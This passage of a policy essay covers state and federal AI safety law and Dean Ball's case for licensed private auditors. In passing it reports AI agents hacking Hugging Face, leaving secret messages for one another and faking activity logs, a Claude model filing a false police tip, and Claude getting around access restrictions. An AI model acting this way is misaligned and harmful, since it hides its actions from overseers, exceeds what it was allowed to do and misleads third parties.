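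OpenAI probably did not have to report the hack. At the August hearing, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold." A few weeks earlier, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI, had examined the law's definition of a reportable incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, at a level the hack did not reach. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes only tests designed to bring out the deceptive behavior itself, and OpenAI was testing hacking skill, although KQED reported that the exclusion covered this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena thought that the hack arguably fell outside the exclusion. They were less sure that the models had deceived OpenAI,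 because no public evidence showed the models hiding what they did, and they thought that a materially higher catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to show.

Some of that evidence arrived in late August, when the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faked logs closely resemble deception against the developer, so the case for a mandatory report is stronger than it was when the state official testified. The catastrophic-risk element is still difficult to establish, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said soon afterward that its upcoming Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own.

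Arnold and Llerena complained that this is backward. Incident reports are supposed to establish the facts, but under SB 53 someone must already know most of them to tell whether a report is due. Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than a date, a short description and the reason the event qualified.

The public learned much more because OpenAI let investigators in, but OpenAI set the terms. The investigators could examine only the 18 days of activity from June 26 to July 13, although the company had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the failure. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced his own investigation of the hack, which may cover some of what they left out.

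Ball had hoped that disclosure would give the public the facts before it had to decide what to do. In this case the facts came out and lawmakers responded, but SB 53's incident rule seems to have had little to do with it. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Other developers had disclosed nothing similar when KQED looked into it in July, though KQED rightly noted that this did not mean they had nothing to disclose.

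### The false police tip

A much smaller case shows the limits of the reporting rule more clearly. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Claude filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about a real killing. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

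SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report. Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, may not have used enough computing power to count as a frontier model. Even if it did, the tip fits none of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody stole the model's weights, nobody was injured or killed, and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. The model misled the police, but the law covers deception only when a model deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A false tip that landed in a spam folder does not show such a risk. The 24-hour rule would not apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

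The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days after Claude submitted the form, and then found it in the site's records. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) described the case while Anthropic was still planning to publish its own account. Anthropic published that account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on October 9. It named none of the organizations involved, partly at their request, and said it had briefed the White House and notified every government agency affected.

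I would not want a law that made companies send the state an urgent report every time a model filled in the wrong form.

The Office of Emergency Services would soon have more reports than it could read. But the pattern is worth knowing about. Anthropic sorted its cases into four groups, including one in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and said that all of them had minimal real-world impact. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could periodically report less urgent events in anonymized, aggregated form. Such a rule would probably have covered the police tip with little burden. The public knows about the tip because Anthropic looked for such cases and chose to disclose them.

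### New York, Illinois and California's second thoughts

New York and Illinois have followed California's model, and all three laws use the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026). New York's bill, too, had an audit requirement, which was removed through months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

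Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026, and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that SB 315 is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Annual audits start in 2028, according to another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, and companies will have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report.

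Researchers who favor the California approach mostly describe it as a beginning. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Ball on its advisory group, calls SB 53 a "critical first step" but says California should ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

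In August 2026, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, also asked California to toughen SB 53, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On November 18, Newsom's office went much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and widen incident reporting. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. If adopted, these recommendations, issued less than a year after SB 53 took effect, would replace much of the discretion the law leaves to developers.

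## Why did Ball call for independent auditors in 2026?

In early June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security," and a day later OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules, as Khan noted in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The order set up a voluntary program for testing frontier models. Ball argued that it would work as a licensing system. He felt vindicated within weeks, when the administration cut off public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model at the time, and OpenAI apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request.

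"Licensing" is a loose description. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Ball calling the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime," but notes that the White House had no specific power to block a release. Anthropic could in theory have ignored its request. The administration did use a legal tool in June, when it forced Anthropic to pull its newest models over export rules, according to The Next Web (2026). A normal license comes with published conditions, but Ball wrote in *What Should Be Done*, a late-June essay in Hyperdimensional, that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval, including the officials who granted it.

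Ball agreed with the administration that the dangers were serious, but he objected to restrictions with no standard or end date. Developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up, and nobody will build $100 billion data centers to serve a hundred approved customers. Developers also need many real users to learn which safeguards work. Ball doubted the government could write a good standard soon. Senior officials had fired the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced AI, within days of his hiring, and the rest of its staff had reportedly spent much of the spring under a stop-work order.

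### Two gaps in the disclosure laws

Ball thought the safety frameworks that California, New York and Illinois already require were the best available starting point, but he wrote that "a static document, no matter how thorough, is not enough." Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer follows its framework. They also cannot see what happens when a company devotes much of its computing power to having AI build better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

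Ball had reached this view before the executive order. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in February, he imagined a country that made Walmart publish its accounts but had no auditors. Investors would have little reason to believe the numbers. He estimated, with the help of OpenAI's Codex, that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1 percent of revenue on average. That is a poor guide to the cost of auditing AI developers, because AI auditors lack the kind of agreed principles that accountants check against.

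Ball had a real example in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which a group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 within 24 hours of the model's release. Ball took no side because he was advising an organization that was drafting a report on the law. But he observed that people were arguing online about OpenAI's framework because there was no trusted body to interpret it. An auditor could settle many such arguments, although a court would not have to accept the auditor's reading.

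The same model illustrated the second gap, since OpenAI said early versions had helped debug the model's own training. Ball thought automated research might, at its slowest, bring noticeably better models every month or two and, at its fastest, bring superintelligence within a few months to two years of starting in earnest. A commenter from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, replied that AI was so far speeding up research by less than 50 percent, and that the dramatic acceleration would come around the point of full automation. Even if progress is that slow, a company may use its most capable AI internally long before the public sees it. SB 53 requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but the company writes them itself.

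### What Ball would do

Ball would start by turning the three states' disclosure laws into a federal one, though he still likes state experiments. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he praised how these laws were converging and warned against leaving decisions to a small group of officials who know little about the technology.

A federal agency or a council of appointed officials would then review applications from private auditors and license those it trusted. Several could operate at once, perhaps with one specializing in cyber risks, another in biology and another in recursive self-improvement.

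The auditors would check whether each developer follows its own framework and how it governs the AI that helps build its next models. Ball expects this to require new methods, such as continuous audits done partly by AI. National security agencies would keep testing models for the threats they understand best.

The government could require the largest developers to be certified, or it could reward certified companies by protecting them from some lawsuits or buying AI only from them. Ball thinks that losing even a voluntary certificate would hurt a developer, because banks and other regulated businesses would avoid uncertified developers and insurers might refuse to cover them.

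He did not choose among these options, which would have quite different effects. Protection from lawsuits would weaken the courts, which Ball had come to rely on by late 2025. If an auditor missed a problem and someone used the model to hurt people, the victims might have no claim against the developer. A government purchasing rule would avoid that, but a company that sells mostly to consumers could ignore it.

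### An old idea with a new job

Ball's call for auditors is better described as an addition to his earlier position than as a reversal. He had defended disclosure as enough new regulation for the time being, but in 2024 he already wanted private evaluators to check developers' work, and his 2025 draft bill would have made developers explain when they bring in outside experts.

Ball had also worked out a detailed plan by April 2025. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that a government commission license competing private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If an auditor proved negligent, the commission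 could revoke its license, and every company it had certified would lose that protection. Much of the plan came from a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets" by the scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

In February 2026, Ball still thought legislators had probably been right to remove the audit requirements from SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because they left open basic questions such as who would qualify as an auditor and how auditors would stay financially independent. He expected the time to be right for audits within a year or two, and thought an insurer could require them without any new law. By June he was recommending a government-backed audit system for the next 6 to 18 months and was open to making it mandatory.

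The 2026 proposal is less demanding in one respect. The private bodies in the 2025 paper would have written their own standards, while the auditors in the June essay would start with whatever standards the developers had written.

Auditors also take over the enforcement job that Ball gave to whistleblowers in 2024. He did not mention whistleblowers in the June essay.

### Why regulate the company?

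Ball would keep the entity-based approach of his 2025 draft bill. He had already argued that model-based thresholds go out of date. He added that the computing power needed for a given capability falls quickly, so a threshold based on computing power soon covers smaller firms it was never meant for. He also argued that future models might differ from one user to the next, and that some of the most important decisions, such as how far to trust AI with a company's own research, may never involve a public release.

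Falling costs also create a problem for Ball's approach. His 2025 paper estimated that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, so companies outside the system will soon be able to build what only the largest companies can build today. Ball argued there that watching the frontier gives the government a preview of what many more people will soon have. This helps others prepare, but it puts no duties on the companies that later build the same capabilities.

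### Should the government do the auditing?

Ball preferred private auditors, though he said it was "not a crazy view" that the government should audit developers itself. He argued that auditors need salaries far above government pay, large amounts of computing power at short notice and the freedom to invent new methods. He also thought foreign governments would be more likely to trust a private body than part of the American government.

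The pay argument is weaker than it looks. In a footnote to his 2025 paper, Ball acknowledged that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable people despite such obstacles. Congress could also exempt an agency from the usual pay rules. CAISI's troubles in 2026 support a different argument, that a public auditor is vulnerable to sudden political changes.

Private auditors are vulnerable to capture because they depend on the industry they check. Only a handful of companies would be large enough to need them, so losing one client could ruin an auditor. In February, Ball listed capture among the dangers, along with audits that become box-ticking and costs that keep new companies out. His 2025 paper suggested making auditors sell their investments in AI companies and limiting how many of their staff come from the industry. The paper's main proposed deterrent,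 revoking an auditor's license, would also punish every careful company that auditor had certified, so officials might hesitate to use it.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) supported licensed private verifiers by pointing out that Boeing does not decide alone whether its planes are fit to fly, and that drug companies do not approve their own drugs. But a public agency makes the final decision in both industries, so these examples support critics who want a public agency at least as much as they support Ball. He makes a good case for having private experts do the technical work, but a much weaker one for letting them make the final decision.

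### Checking companies against their own rules

Ball called it a "legitimate criticism" that his auditors would only check whether companies keep promises they wrote themselves. He repeated his argument that nobody yet knows how to write good safety rules, and added that the leading developers are in the best position to try. He hopes that experts will agree on good practices after a few years of audits, and that either the private bodies or a government agency could then write common standards. He has no preference yet between the two.

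A developer with a weak framework could still pass its audit, and strict auditing would give companies another reason to promise less. Audits also might not end the improvised licensing that prompted the essay. Officials who feared Fable wanted to know that it was safe, and a finding that Anthropic had followed its own plan might not have reassured them.

Some critics want binding rules for how companies develop AI. Ball himself wrote in February that the United States had no cybersecurity rules for frontier developers and no testing requirements for AI that other AI had engineered. He opposed adding such rules "at this time" because he doubted that officials could improve on what the companies were doing. His doubt seems reasonable for safety tests, which have to change as models do. It is less convincing for protecting model weights from theft, since governments and companies have decades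 of experience securing valuable data.

The plan is also slow. Ball admits that it will take time to pass a law and build up the auditors, and he expects common standards only after a few more years. In the fastest scenario he described in February, superintelligence could arrive before then.

A paper summarized in *Import AI 456* (Clark, 2026) recommended a similar sequence, urging governments to require public disclosure and private reports to an agency, and then to set up audits. But it also called for governments to spend an "extraordinary amount" of money and political capital on keeping their options open, a much bigger role than Ball has in mind.

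### Kokotajlo's more demanding plan

Kokotajlo has gone much further since he and Ball wrote their 2024 proposal. He and his colleagues now favor "total research transparency" as part of a US-China agreement to keep AI development safe. Companies would publish nearly all frontier research, including their code and algorithms. They would keep model weights in secure data centers, where a limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make the weights hard to steal. Anyone could buy computing time there and run experiments on unfinished models.

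Kokotajlo's group also considered a system closer to Ball's, in which auditors work inside the data centers and publish redacted reports. The group worried that a company could fool a few overstretched auditors more easily than it could fool the whole research community. It accepts that openness would leak many more advances in algorithms, by its very rough estimate about 67 percent under full transparency, compared with 47 percent under the auditor system. In 2024, by contrast, Ball and Kokotajlo would have let companies keep their methods secret.

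Kokotajlo's argument is strongest for judging whether a company's safety reasoning is sound, because many critics will find more mistakes than a few will. But a small team with full access could probably determine whether the company ran the tests it promised. Kokotajlo's plan also depends on cooperation with China, while Ball's version needs only Congress to act. Ball wrote in 2025 that there was "currently no path" to global governance of advanced AI.

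### Ball's job and other ties

Ball has ties to several organizations that could benefit from a market in AI audits. One is Fathom, which promotes private auditors that it calls independent verification organizations. In February he disclosed that he was also an unpaid adviser to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and that he advised and held a small stake in the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance startup.

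Ball is Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI and reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. His team works on legislative proposals and the company's internal governance. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that OpenAI would have no say over his newsletter, his posts on X or his next book, although he might have to stay silent about lawsuits and confidential plans. He published the June essay before he started there, and opened it by stating that it contains no "official or unofficial view of OpenAI."

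The Next Web commented that his move blurred the line between writing the rules and benefiting from them. He had published his support for private auditors more than a year earlier, so the job does not explain it. But he now works for a company they would audit, which is a good reason to be careful with anything he says about how strict the auditors should be.

OpenAI has since moved in the same direction. In September its chief global affairs officer, Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). A few days later he backed independent audits in a federal bill, the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It is unclear how much Ball influenced either decision.

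### What Congress has done with the idea

Ball wrote in June that the Great American AI Act came "very close" to his proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released the discussion draft on June 4. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire auditors certified by CAISI. It also included whistleblower protections and a three-year limit on state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labor groups all objected to the draft.

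On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked Hugging Face, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on the draft. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes rules that grow stricter with a company's size. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, the same spending figure as in Ball's 2025 draft, would have to follow its published framework and undergo an annual audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to give a licensed verifier continuous access to their unredacted records.

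The bill goes further than Ball's essay. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers could no longer promise as little as they liked. The verifiers would judge whether, given a developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Ball complained in 2024 that nobody knew what "reasonable care" meant for AI, and this test seems no clearer.

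The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension would last 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, and the company could challenge the order in court. Federal officials could not restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. This would replace much of the improvised licensing with a process that companies could understand and contest.

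The FRONTIER Act would block new state obligations on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors aimed that clause at laws like SB 53. Their summary includes no whistleblower protections. California's protections might survive, because the summary does not list whistleblowing among the subjects states could no longer regulate.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing AI during tests (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee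 this Summer*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
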